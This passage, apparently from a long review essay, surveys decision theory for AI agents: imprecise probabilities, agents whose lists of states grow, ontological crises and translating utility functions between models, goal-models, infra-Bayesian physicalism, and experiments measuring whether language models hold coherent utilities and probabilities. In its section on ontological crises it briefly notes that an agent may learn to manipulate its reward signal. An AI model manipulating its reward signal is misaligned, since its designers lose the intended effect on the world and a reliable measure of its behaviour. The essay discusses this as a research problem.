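Suppose the agent's hypothesis is that the chance of heads lies between 1/3 and 2/3 and may change from toss to toss. The fair coin fits this hypothesis. In the worst case a ticket on heads is worth 33 cents, and so is a ticket on tails, so the agent refuses both at 60 cents and keeps its money. But it also refuses a ticket at 40 cents, which would earn it 10 cents a toss on average.

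This approach still requires realizability, but in a weaker form. The truth has to lie inside at least one of the sets, which is much easier to achieve than having the exact truth on the list. If the real chance of heads were 0.9, the agent's hypothesis would be as false as the earlier ones. The agent could avoid this by widening the set to include every chance from 0 to 1, but then it would never pay anything for any ticket.

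### How large should the list be?

Dominitz and Manski think intelligence matters most in specifying the possible states of the world. Decision theory applies to machines as much as to people, and in both cases someone has to specify these states before the theory can recommend anything. They suggest that intelligence is a general ability to specify a realistic set of states, which neither excludes possibilities without good reason nor ignores credible information. They don't regard fast calculation as intelligence, since a pocket calculator can do that.

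An agent that allows too few or too many possible probabilities can misjudge which options are dominated. For example, an agent might judge tickets that pay $1 on heads by their average gain. If it allows only a 2/3 chance of heads, it will find that refusing a 60-cent ticket is dominated, although refusing is right. If it allows every chance from 0 to 1 despite good evidence that the coin is fair, it can't rule out refusing a 40-cent ticket, although that ticket is a bargain.

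Dominitz and Manski give the example of a May 2024 election poll in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. That range is too wide to be useful, and polling more people at the same response rate wouldn't narrow it. If we assume that nonrespondents resemble respondents, his support was 54.4%, but Dominitz and Manski don't consider that assumption credible. They recommend assuming a limit on how far the two groups could differ, and using evidence such as follow-up studies to set it.

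Dominitz and Manski doubt that current AI systems will handle missing data better than people do. The machine-learning research they found mostly fills in missing data by assuming that it resembles the data at hand. This is evidence about which methods are common, not about what AI systems can do, because they didn't test any system on a missing-data problem. They accept that a future AI might find an approach nobody can now imagine. Their more general argument doesn't depend on these doubts, since even a superintelligent machine would have to decide which states of the world to consider.

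They also don't offer a test for whether a set of states is realistic, and they admit that the word "realistic" just moves the vagueness elsewhere. They explain that probabilities don't settle the matter, because adding a state takes probability away from the old ones. An agent therefore can't compare a short list of states with a long one by asking how probable the old states are under each.

### Letting the list of states grow

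Another approach lets the agent start with a short list of states and extend it. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, imagine a spacecraft that has explored its home planet and then arrives somewhere its model did not include. Its table of values has no entry for the new state, so their rule enters the average value of the states already in the table. The agent then learns from experience as usual. Karni and Vierø left such judgements to the agent, but a program needs a rule for making them.

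In the prescribing program, being well was worth 10 and being ill about 8.2. When the program meets its first deaf patient, it would value his condition at the average of the two, about 9.1, which is higher than being ill. Zhu and colleagues want the first guess to be too high, because an agent that overrates a state will return to it, see the results and correct its mistake, but may never return to a state it underrates. To make sure that the average is high enough, they assume a *homeland condition*, under which unknown states are very probably no more valuable than the average known one. They also prove that multiplying the average by any number below 1 can destroy the guarantee. This optimism suits a simulator better than a hospital, where the program would have to deafen more patients to learn that its guess was too high.

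They measure performance by *regret*, the total reward the agent loses compared with one that knew the best policy from the start. Suppose there are S states, A actions and T rounds of H steps each. With high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is at most about

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

None of the terms grows faster than √T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The first two terms also apply to the method that Zhu and colleagues adapted, which is given all the states from the beginning. The third term arises from not knowing the states in advance. Zhu and colleagues describe the result as comparable with the best existing methods, but the third term is larger than the first unless there are at least H × S actions. With 10 steps, 100 states and 4 actions, it is about 16 times as large as the first.

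The proof also assumes that any action in any state can lead directly to every other state. With 10 steps, 10,000 rounds and 95% confidence, each of these transitions must have a probability of at least 0.4%. The agent then very probably discovers every state within the first 100 rounds. In medicine, every prescription would need to have at least a 1 in 250 chance of causing each condition on the full list. The body of the paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how well the method works when this assumption fails.

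The method also requires the agent to notice that a state is new. It might notice a deaf patient, but the doctor learned from follow-up records that "cure" had covered two conditions. A program that recorded both as "well" would never encounter a state it didn't recognize, so its list would never grow.

### Small agents in a big world

Researchers in *continual learning*, which studies systems that keep learning while in use, have mostly given up on a complete model. Khurram Javed and Sutton argue in their *big world hypothesis* (2024) that the world is so much bigger than any agent that it can't learn a fixed best solution and should keep adjusting an approximate one. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) describe the agent's task as choosing what information to take in, keep and discard. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) interprets the hypothesis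 as a call for *tracking* instead of memorising.

Tracking would have helped the agent with the coin. It could have ignored its two hypotheses and used the share of heads in the last 100 tosses as its estimate of the chance of heads. With a fair coin, this estimate is within 10 percentage points of the truth about 95% of the time. If somebody swapped the coin for a biased one, the estimate would catch up within 100 tosses. But the estimate never becomes more accurate than that, even if the coin stays the same forever.

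Lewandowski and colleagues try to prove that an agent inside its world must keep learning, however large it is. They give it a goal called *interactivity*, which rewards behaviour that keeps getting more complex while remaining predictable from the agent's own past. An agent that stops learning does badly at this. That result follows largely from the choice of goal, because in practice they measure interactivity by how much continued learning improves the agent's predictions. Other goals can be met without learning, as when a thermostat keeps a room warm. In their tests, standard deep neural networks struggled to sustain interactivity. Simpler *linear* networks, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs, sustained it better as they grew larger.

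A more practical question is whether an agent should revise its old model when the world changes or start again. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) compares the two approaches in a series of four worlds with changing rules. The table shows the results for one language model, Gemma-4-31B. A score of 100 means that its model of a world matched the truth perfectly. The table omits the first world because there was no earlier model to revise.

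| | World B | World C | World D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts again in each world | 93.4 | 70.5 | 90.2 | 84.7 |
| Revises its old model | 94.4 | 94.3 | 79.9 | 89.5 |

On average, revising was better than starting again for all three language models in the study, by 3.5 to 9.7 points. But in World D, starting again was better for all three, because the revised world model kept a rule that no longer existed and went on predicting its effects. An agent in a changing world must therefore find out which old possibilities to drop, as well as add new ones.

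These agents were at least revising explicit models of their worlds, which is more than Naudé expected in 2023, when he wrote that AI still couldn't deal with problems as they arose. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points to language-model agents that explore open-ended simulated worlds and build up skills as they go. It conjectures that a large enough agent could pass the test of continual learning that it proposes. But such an agent might pass without learning anything during the test if it had already acquired most of the solution in training. The paper therefore recommends reporting a system's size, training data and computing costs alongside its score, and would count success by a small system that learned the task during the test as stronger evidence of continual learning.

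## What happens to an agent's goals when its concepts change?

An agent's *ontology* is the set of basic concepts in which it describes the world and states its goals. When the agent revises its model of the world, it may have to drop some of these concepts. If its utility function assigns values to the dropped concepts, the agent can no longer use that function to evaluate the futures it now thinks possible. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011).

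People have such crises too. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a woman who loses her faith in God and has to rebuild her preferences because her old goals came from a religious view of life.

When the doctor split "cure" in two, her old concept still applied to the same patients, and she only had to value its parts. A medieval doctor who wanted to balance her patients' four humours would have a harder problem if she read a modern textbook, because nothing in the body corresponds to that balance. If she wanted balance only because she thought it made people well, she can give it up and look for something that does. She is in serious trouble only if balance was her final goal. A machine could easily have such a goal if its designers wrote the concept into its utility function.

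In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility depends on temperature, which depends on how atoms move. If the agent adopts a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them.

One way to avoid the problem is to define utility in terms of the agent's inputs, as AIXI does with its reward signal, because the set of possible inputs stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders want an agent to change its environment in certain ways, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

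### A map between two corridors

De Blanc instead proposes translating the utility function from the old model into the new one. He works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes with some probability, and the agent receives a signal that depends on the new state.

In his example, a robot believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions.

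1. For each model, write a table T of transition probabilities for each action, and a table A of what the robot sees in each state.

2. Look for a map φ that gives, for each new state, a probability for each old state. Look also for a map ψ in the other direction. (De Blanc calls it φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse.)

3. Score the two maps by how well each model can simulate the other. To predict a move in the new corridor, the robot can translate its position into the old model with φ, make the move there, and translate the result back with ψ. Good maps therefore satisfy, as nearly as possible,

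   ψ T_old φ ≈ T_new and φ T_new ψ ≈ T_old for every action

   A_old φ ≈ A_new and A_new ψ ≈ A_old

   De Blanc measures each gap by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average extra surprise from using the approximate prediction instead of the true one.

4. Choose the maps with the smallest total gap. De Blanc's program starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements.

5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to:

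   U_new(s) = Σ φ(t given s) × U_old(t)

(His printed formula applies an extra map to the tables of what the robot sees, which gives them the wrong size, but his description in words is correct.)

The table shows the best map from ten runs, with its probabilities rounded. The last column shows what would happen to a different goal, under which the four old positions were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| New position | Old position | Utility of the original goal | Utility of the graded goal |
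|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The robot still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. But the simulation isn't perfect, because four positions can't exactly represent five. If the robot steps right from the middle of the new corridor, it certainly arrives at position 4, but the translated prediction gives that outcome a probability of only 0.36, which corresponds to about 1.5 bits of surprise.

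De Blanc admits that, with some stretching, one could also argue for standing one step short of the right end, since the corridor is longer than the robot thought. This concession matters because "stand at the right end" and "stand three steps from the left end" are different goals that have the same utility function in the old corridor. If the designers chose the goal because a charger is three steps from the left end, the robot should now go to position 4. The method sends it to position 5 because the two right ends look the same to the robot and respond the same way to its movements, and the old utility function doesn't record why the designers wanted it there.

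### When two maps fit equally well

De Blanc asks for a map that depends only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. The map should match the models exactly if they have the same structure, and nearly exactly if their structures are nearly the same. These requirements don't always determine a single map.

Suppose a robot can press the switch of a lamp inside a closed cupboard. Its model has two states, "lit" and "dark". Pressing the switch changes one into the other, waiting changes nothing, and the robot never sees the lamp. Its utility is 1 if the lamp is lit and 0 if it is dark. The robot then adopts an electrical model with two states, "current flows" and "no current flows". In this model too, pressing the switch changes one state into the other.

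One map translates "current flows" as "lit", and another translates it as "dark". Both reproduce every transition and signal, so both have a total gap of zero. But the robot tries to keep the current flowing under the first map and to stop it under the second. A person would immediately choose the first map because she knows that current makes lamps shine, a fact that connects the two models but is in neither of them.

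The same tie arises whenever swapping some of the old states would change the agent's utility without changing anything it can do or see. If the robot could see the lamp, its signals would break the tie. The method is least reliable for goals about things the agent can't observe. Yet de Blanc rejected reward signals so that agents could have goals about the world beyond their inputs. The robot's beliefs about the present could sometimes help, but de Blanc's score doesn't use them. For example, if the robot was 90% sure that the lamp was lit and is now 90% sure that current is flowing, the first map fits better.

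De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors, actions and time steps. He suggests that in practice a programmer could specify a whole family of models and translate the utility function into each of them before switching the agent on. The agent would then never meet a model for which it had no utilities. But the programmer would need a list of every model the agent might later adopt, so this approach still assumes a stable list, though of models instead of states.

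### Goals as models of what the agent wants

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in 2025 that expected utility theory treats beliefs and goals as separate, although both rest on concepts that learning changes. The doctor's case fits his description, because she used the concept of a "cure" in both a probability and a utility and had to revise them together when she read the follow-up records. A defender of the theory can reply that the separation is still useful between such revisions, because it lets a doctor and a patient agree about a drug's odds while disagreeing about whether the risk is worth taking.

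In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Ngo proposes replacing utility functions with *goal-models*. A goal-model is the same kind of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. He calls the idea "fairly inchoate" because he doesn't know exactly what a world model is.

Ngo describes utility functions as "global but shallow" and goal-models as "local but deep". A utility function assigns a number to every possible world, usually based on a few simple features, such as how much people consume. An architect who wants to build a great cathedral has a goal-model, a detailed idea of how its parts should fit together. But she may not be able to say how far a given cathedral falls short of her ideal, or whether she would rather have a 30% chance of one cathedral or a 60% chance of another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom requires her to have an answer,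 but Ngo thinks this is the wrong question to ask her.

Ngo compares an agent that is close to its goal to a rocket locked onto a target. The rocket keeps checking and correcting its course, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. This works less well far from the goal. A school student who wants to run a large company can't steer towards that job yet, and first has to choose between plans by how likely each is to succeed. Ngo suggests that people get their standards for such choices from another goal-model, which represents the kind of person they take themselves to be.

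The doctor's choice between drugs is hard to fit into this account. She has to compare a 0.6 chance of a cure with a 0.8 chance, and a detailed idea of a healthy patient doesn't determine how much risk of harm she should accept. Her idea of herself as a careful doctor might incline her towards drug A, but Ngo doesn't explain how it would give her anything as definite as the 0.7 she assigned to "no change".

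One reader of the post offers *decision transformers* as a working example. These systems learn to predict recorded behaviour, such as games played by many people, then act by predicting what a player who won would do. They have no utility function and often perform well, but the reader warns that they don't reliably choose the action most likely to succeed. Suppose players attack in 10% of games and win 90% of those, and defend in the other 90% and win half. Attacking is better, but only one winner in six attacked, so a system that imitates winners will usually defend.

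Another reader, not Ngo, connects goal-models to ontological crises. If a goal includes an account of how its parts fit together and why, the agent has more information for revising the goal when one part turns out not to exist. Suppose the medieval doctor's picture of a healthy patient included a good appetite, sound sleep and an even temperature, all of which she attributed to balanced humours. When she stops believing in humours, she still has the rest of the picture and can look for its real causes. A utility function that scored only the balance of humours would leave her with nothing from which to rebuild her goal. This advantage is plausible, but nobody in the discussion gives a procedure for repairing the goal.

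### Valuing computations instead of physical states

Other researchers think utility functions can survive a change of concepts if they apply to the right kind of thing. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* builds on Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian theory of beliefs and attaches value to the computations that physical processes carry out. The utility function therefore isn't defined in terms of atoms or quantum fields. Like Demski, Kosoy and Appel deny that value belongs to physical states.

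Each of the agent's hypotheses can have its own set of physical states, but all of them share one fixed list of computer programs and possible outputs. A procedure called the *bridge transform* works out from a hypothesis which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world depends on the program's output. Suppose a program will output 0 or 1, and the agent doesn't know which. If a light comes on with probability 0.9 when the output is 1 and 0.2 when it is 0, then the universe runs the program with probability at least 0.7, the difference between the two. This only makes sense if the agent is uncertain about the output. An agent that already knows 2 + 2 is 4 can't test whether the universe is computing the sum by asking how things would look if the answer were 5.

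To build an agent that wants diamonds, a designer first defines "diamond" within some theory of physics, such as one with atoms and chemical bonds. If the agent later decides that the world consists of quantum fields, it checks whether those fields carry out the computations that would simulate a diamond in the old theory. If they do, it concludes that a diamond exists. The agent can keep its original concept because it treats the old theory as a pattern to look for in the new one. Kosoy and Appel don't yet know how to do this when the old theory involves chance.

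They also explain why they don't simply add a map from physical states to the agent's concepts, as de Blanc does. A hypothesis that contains such a map needs little extra complexity to include absurd laws, such as that a constant of nature doubles if all paperclips are red. An agent that favours simple hypotheses would then take these laws too seriously.

The theory restricts what an agent can value. Under this restriction, which Kosoy and Appel call the *monotonicity principle*, running more computations can never make the world worse. The restriction arises because the bridge transform can establish that the universe runs a program but never that it doesn't, since a closer look might reveal further computations, and the agent assumes the worst about what it can't rule out.

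Suppose an agent can have only two experiences, being in a pleasant red room or a painful green one. The middle column of the table shows the losses a designer might intend, where a larger loss is worse. The last column shows the losses the agent will act on.

| What the agent experiences | Intended loss | Loss it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Red room only | 0 | 5 |
| Both rooms | 5 | 5 |
| Neither room | 3 | 8 |
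| Green room only | 8 | 8 |

"Red room only" gets a loss of 5 because the agent can't rule out that it is also in the green room. "Neither room" gets a loss of 8 because the agent might be in the green room alone. The agent can't prefer not existing to a life of pain, even though its designer wanted it to. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is always the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself never makes things worse, however much the copy suffers.

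Kosoy and Appel find this odd, since people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. They consider several responses, including that humans aren't perfect physicalists, that the theory contains a mistake, and that we should accept the principle. They expect the principle to do little damage in practice, because an AI would rarely have to choose between destroying everything and something even worse. A year later, one of them wrote that this was still the strongest objection to the theory, and that every solution they knew of meant accepting something philosophically strange.

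Even without this restriction, the theory assumes a stable list, though of programs rather than physical states. This is an improvement because discoveries in physics don't change what a program is. But a designer still has to express the goal as a computation, and a goal based on a false theory remains unattainable. If no physical process simulates the humours, the medieval doctor's agent will search for a balance that doesn't exist.

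### When is it worth refining your values?

De Blanc's robot changes its concepts because it has found a better model. An agent can also pause before a decision to ask whether its concepts make all the distinctions it cares about. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) ask when this is worth doing. Free information is guaranteed not to hurt an expected utility maximiser, and they wanted a similar guarantee for learning about one's own values.

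They use the Jeffrey–Bolker framework. The agent takes one of her acts and splits it into two more specific acts, using a distinction she hasn't considered before. She doesn't know in advance what the distinction will be, but she has probabilities for how much she will value the two versions. Suppose the doctor is about to prescribe drug A, which scores 0.81. She thinks there is an even chance that, if she reflects, she will find two ways of prescribing it that differ in a respect she cares about, such as whether she discusses the risks with the patient first. In that case, one version will be worth 0.91 and the other 0.71. Otherwise both will be worth 0.81. If she reflects and then picks the better version, her expected utility is

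0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.86

London and Mohseni prove that the expected gain is always positive if the agent splits her best act, reflection costs nothing, and three conditions hold:

- Her current value for the act equals the value she expects to give it after reflection. They call this the *refinement reflection principle*.
- She thinks it possible that the two versions will differ in value.
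- She gives both versions a positive probability.

The proof needs only the fact that the larger of two numbers is greater than any weighted average of them, unless they are equal. Before reflecting, the doctor gets the average of the two versions, and afterwards she can choose the better one. If each round of reflection uses up a fixed amount of utility, and later rounds bring smaller and smaller gains, she should continue as long as the expected gain is at least that amount. In this example, she should reflect if the amount is 0.02 and prescribe without reflecting if it is 0.06.

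The gain can be larger when two people disagree. In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange. They think they must either divide it or fight over it, until they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. If each cares only about one part, and the two parts are equally valuable, giving the arborist the seeds and the baker the rind is worth twice as much to each as half an orange. The results for games of pure conflict apply only when the players think their interests might not be completely opposed, which rules out chess and poker.

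The reflection principle is the hardest condition to meet. If the doctor expects that thinking harder about a new drug will usually make her like it less, she must lower its value now by exactly the amount she expects. She had the same problem with the catch-all state. The theorem also requires that she can choose between the two versions. She can decide whether to discuss the risks, but not whether a cured patient relapses. Splitting "cure" therefore doesn't guarantee her this gain, although it may show her that she should switch drugs.

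London and Mohseni also assume there is something for the agent to get right. They compare her with an ideal agent who has considered every possible distinction, and they treat her present values as a coarse version of that agent's values. On this view, every concept she has now survives as a combination of finer ones. This is true of "cure" but not of the balance of humours.

### What would a correct translation preserve?

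Formal criteria exist for translating a goal into new concepts after some kinds of change, but each allows several translations. When a concept splits, Jeffrey's averaging formula doesn't determine whether the value of the whole or the values of its parts should change. Dietrich's first rule constrains the utilities of outcomes that a discovery leaves unaffected, but not the utility of a new one. De Blanc's score applies when one model replaces another of similar structure, but it doesn't determine whether the robot should want the current on or off.

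De Blanc judged his result in the corridor example by whether it agreed with intuition. A designer who understands both models can check any translation the same way. But de Blanc points out that programmers may not understand an ontology that an agent has learned from experience, and then they can't tell whether the translated goal is the one they meant.

Designers could record why they chose a goal as well as the goal itself. A robot with a record that it was supposed to stand near a charger would go to the right place in the longer corridor, and a medieval doctor who remembered that she wanted balanced humours for her patients' sake would keep trying to help them after she stopped believing in humours. This helps as long as the new model still contains the concepts used in the reason. A model with a fifth position still contains chargers, but a more radical change could leave the robot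 with the same problem about chargers that it had about the end of the corridor.

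## Do language models have stable preferences and a stable model of the world?

De Blanc's robot had a utility function written by its designers, but nobody writes one for a language model, a program that learns to predict text and is then trained further to answer questions helpfully. If the model has anything like preferences, researchers have to infer them from its answers, much as Savage inferred a man's beliefs from the egg he bet on.

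### Fitting utilities to answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the most ambitious attempt to test whether language models have stable preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all from 2024. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, varying the order of the two outcomes.

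The answers varied too, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome a bell curve of utilities instead of a single number. If outcome x has mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a kayak has a mean of 1, ten dollars has a mean of 0, and both variances are 0.5. The model should then choose the kayak 84% of the time. A computer program searches for the means and variances that best fit the recorded choices, then predicts choices that it hasn't seen. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of them, favouring pairs whose utilities looked close.

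Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured the gap between two outcomes by the gambles a person would accept, whereas this method uses how reliably the model picks the better one. MacIver had complained that real agents choose somewhat randomly between outcomes they value almost equally, and this method uses that randomness to estimate how far apart the outcomes are.

The fitted utilities predicted choices better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were random. Mazeika and colleagues also included lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller for more capable models. When the largest models answered open questions,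 they named the outcome with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge with scale, which is roughly what we would expect from the argument from exploitation.

Utility functions fit the choices of later models at least as well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure on seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, with outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of unseen choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic. But the paper argues that a consistent ranking does not necessarily motivate a model's behaviour.

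The rarity of cycles supports transitivity, although a list that runs from a kayak to an asteroid strike contains many easy comparisons, whereas the doctor's cycle arose among three similar drugs. The lottery results support independence and continuity jointly, because those axioms together make utility linear in probability.

The experiments barely test completeness, because the models could not decline to choose. Sometimes a model answered "A" whichever outcome was labeled A. Mazeika and colleagues count this as indifference, which improves their predictions. But a model that couldn't compare the outcomes might answer the same way. Adding ten dollars to one outcome could distinguish indifference from an inability to compare, as the small improvement to drug A did for the doctor.

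### When the format changes the answer

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities depended on how they asked the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options and placed the questions within unrelated software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini barely changed.

Changing the answer format matters more. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave 180 questions from international opinion surveys to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for a number instead of words. These format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries' average answers, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

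They also asked the models to compare 600 pairs of cover letters, with the letters in each pair expressing opposite cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating moved the average preference between long-term and short-term outlooks by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, a large effect for an instruction unrelated to the applicant.

In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues challenge Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose the midpoint every time. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it again favoured some countries over others.

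Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this, noting that a model may deny such a preference when asked outright. A defender could add that training teaches models to give the neutral answer, and that a forced choice gets past the training. Savage defined preference as what someone would pick from just two options, which favours the forced choice. But if GPT-4o is neutral between countries, it should save nine Americans rather than one Japanese person, and the fitted exchange rate implies that it would save the Japanese person. Offering it that choice, with a neutral answer available, would be a better test than either scale.

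The preferences a model expresses can also depend on the task it is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. In one experiment, the models ranked 15 countries on six traits, such as having "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. Comparing every pair of tasks for each model and trait gave 300 comparisons, and the rankings differed significantly in 37% of them. Chance alone would produce about 5%. Greater capability didn't bring greater stability here, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, with 33 significant differences out of 60, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15.

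In a second experiment, with 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories survived a change of task, but rankings within a category often didn't. Exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, changed by a factor of 2.47 at the median. A fairly small change in utility can do this. Mazeika and colleagues describe the utility of saving N lives in a country by a curve of the form

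U(N) = a × ln N + b

If two countries have the same a, one life in the first is worth e^(d/a) lives in the second, where d is the difference between their values of b. If a is 0.5, raising d by 0.45 on a utility scale that runs from about −3 to 3 multiplies the exchange rate by about 2.5. A model's exchange rates can therefore be unstable even when its ranking of outcomes is fairly stable. This matters because expected utility depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order.

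One can defend the fixed utility function by treating writing a Reddit post and writing a school essay as different situations with different outcomes. This defense works like adding regret to the Allais outcomes and has the same drawback: if every task may have its own utilities, then utilities measured under one task predict little about the next.

### Testing the axioms one at a time

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tests each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms separately on small open models such as Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B.

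| Axiom | What the model had to do | What counted as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Choose between two options, shown in both orders | Declining to compare them, or an answer that depended on the order |
| Transitivity | Compare three options in pairs | A cycle |
| Continuity | Choose between $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10, while the chance of $30 rose from 0 to 100% in steps of five points | Switching more than once |
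| Independence | Compare two lotteries, then compare them again after mixing the same third lottery into both | A reversed preference |

Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately. Tak and colleagues think models that answer immediately often fail even basic requirements.

Two of the tests are weaker than the axioms they check. The doctor who violated continuity by refusing any risk of harm would still pass the continuity test, because she would turn down a drug at every chance of a cure up to 95% and accept it at 100%, switching only once. No finite set of questions can avoid this problem, because continuity has no content for a finite collection of options, as *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out.

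The sample question for independence offers a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Somebody who makes Allais's choices would pass that too, since the first option is better whatever her attitude to risk. Tak and colleagues also instructed the models to maximise their money in both of these tests. A model that follows this instruction isn't revealing preferences of its own, so the score mostly measures whether it can calculate an average, and reasoning would help with that. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) supports this reading. It finds that models form two clusters in risky choices, with reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 in one and conversational models in the other, and that training for mathematical reasoning seems to determine which cluster a model falls into.

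In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose among investments with different average returns and risks, without giving them a goal. The models had to reply with a single letter. For models whose internal workings are public, they could read the *logit*, the score the model gives each possible reply before it picks one. If the logits of A and B are u(A) and u(B), then at the standard sampling temperature of 1, the odds of choosing A over B are e^(u(A) − u(B)) to 1. Logits can therefore serve as utilities, which then don't have to be estimated from repeated choices.

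Every model was risk-averse, though to different degrees. The models satisfied transitivity and continuity perfectly or almost perfectly. Buchanan and Foster measured completeness only as the chance that a model replies with one of the letters on offer. The models did worst when Buchanan and Foster moved an option to another position or added a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the first two. Suppose the gap between A and B is 2, so the odds of choosing A are about 7.4 to 1. If the extra option cuts the gap to 1, the odds fall to about 2.7 to 1. The model still usually chooses A, but the extra option could have reversed the choice if the gap had been near zero to begin with.

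This breaks a condition called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Their theory assumes that a preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available. Sen's polite guest had a reason to let the other slices of cake affect her choice, but a bad investment that nobody has to buy gives no such reason.

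*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) provides indirect evidence about completeness. It tests whether models can tell, from a description of someone's preferences, which of two bundles that person would choose. In one check, both models always answered correctly when the description determined the choice, but they almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", when it left the bundles incomparable. If models invent rankings to fill gaps in someone else's preferences, their willingness to answer "A" or "B" about their own is weak evidence that their own preferences are complete.

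### Are the probabilities coherent?

An expected utility maximiser needs probabilities as well as utilities. In Trhlik and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked countries by life expectancy differently between the two tasks in six of the ten pairs, although a country's life expectancy doesn't depend on whether the task is an essay or a video.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested probabilities directly. They asked language models for the probabilities of events constructed from stock returns, then calculated the largest profit that somebody could guarantee by betting against the answers. Andrews gives the formula for such a measure. If the model assigns probability p(E) to each event E, and the bettor stakes b(E) on it, the measure is

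L = the largest value, over all stakes whose sizes add up to at most 1, of the bettor's profit in the worst state

where the profit in a state is the sum of b(E) × (1 − p(E)) over the events that happen, minus the sum of b(E) × p(E) over those that don't. A negative stake is a bet against the event. In the earlier example of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, L is 0.1, which the bettor gets by staking half against each. By a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, L is zero exactly when some proper probability distribution fits all the answers.

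Andrews and Sarkar found substantial incoherence in the answers. It increased when the events had richer logical relations, and adding irrelevant details to the question could make it ten times as large. The answers conflict with one another, so we can detect the incoherence without knowing what happened to the shares.

Training can reduce such faults. Andrews cites a 2026 experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which language models failed to apply Bayes' rule correctly, but did much better after training on the predictions of a program that applied it. He also warns that a model could pass every test of this kind and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

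### Do capable agents need a world model?

A system that gives inconsistent answers might still have a world model and report it badly. Jonathan Richens and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that we can recover this model from the agent's behaviour.

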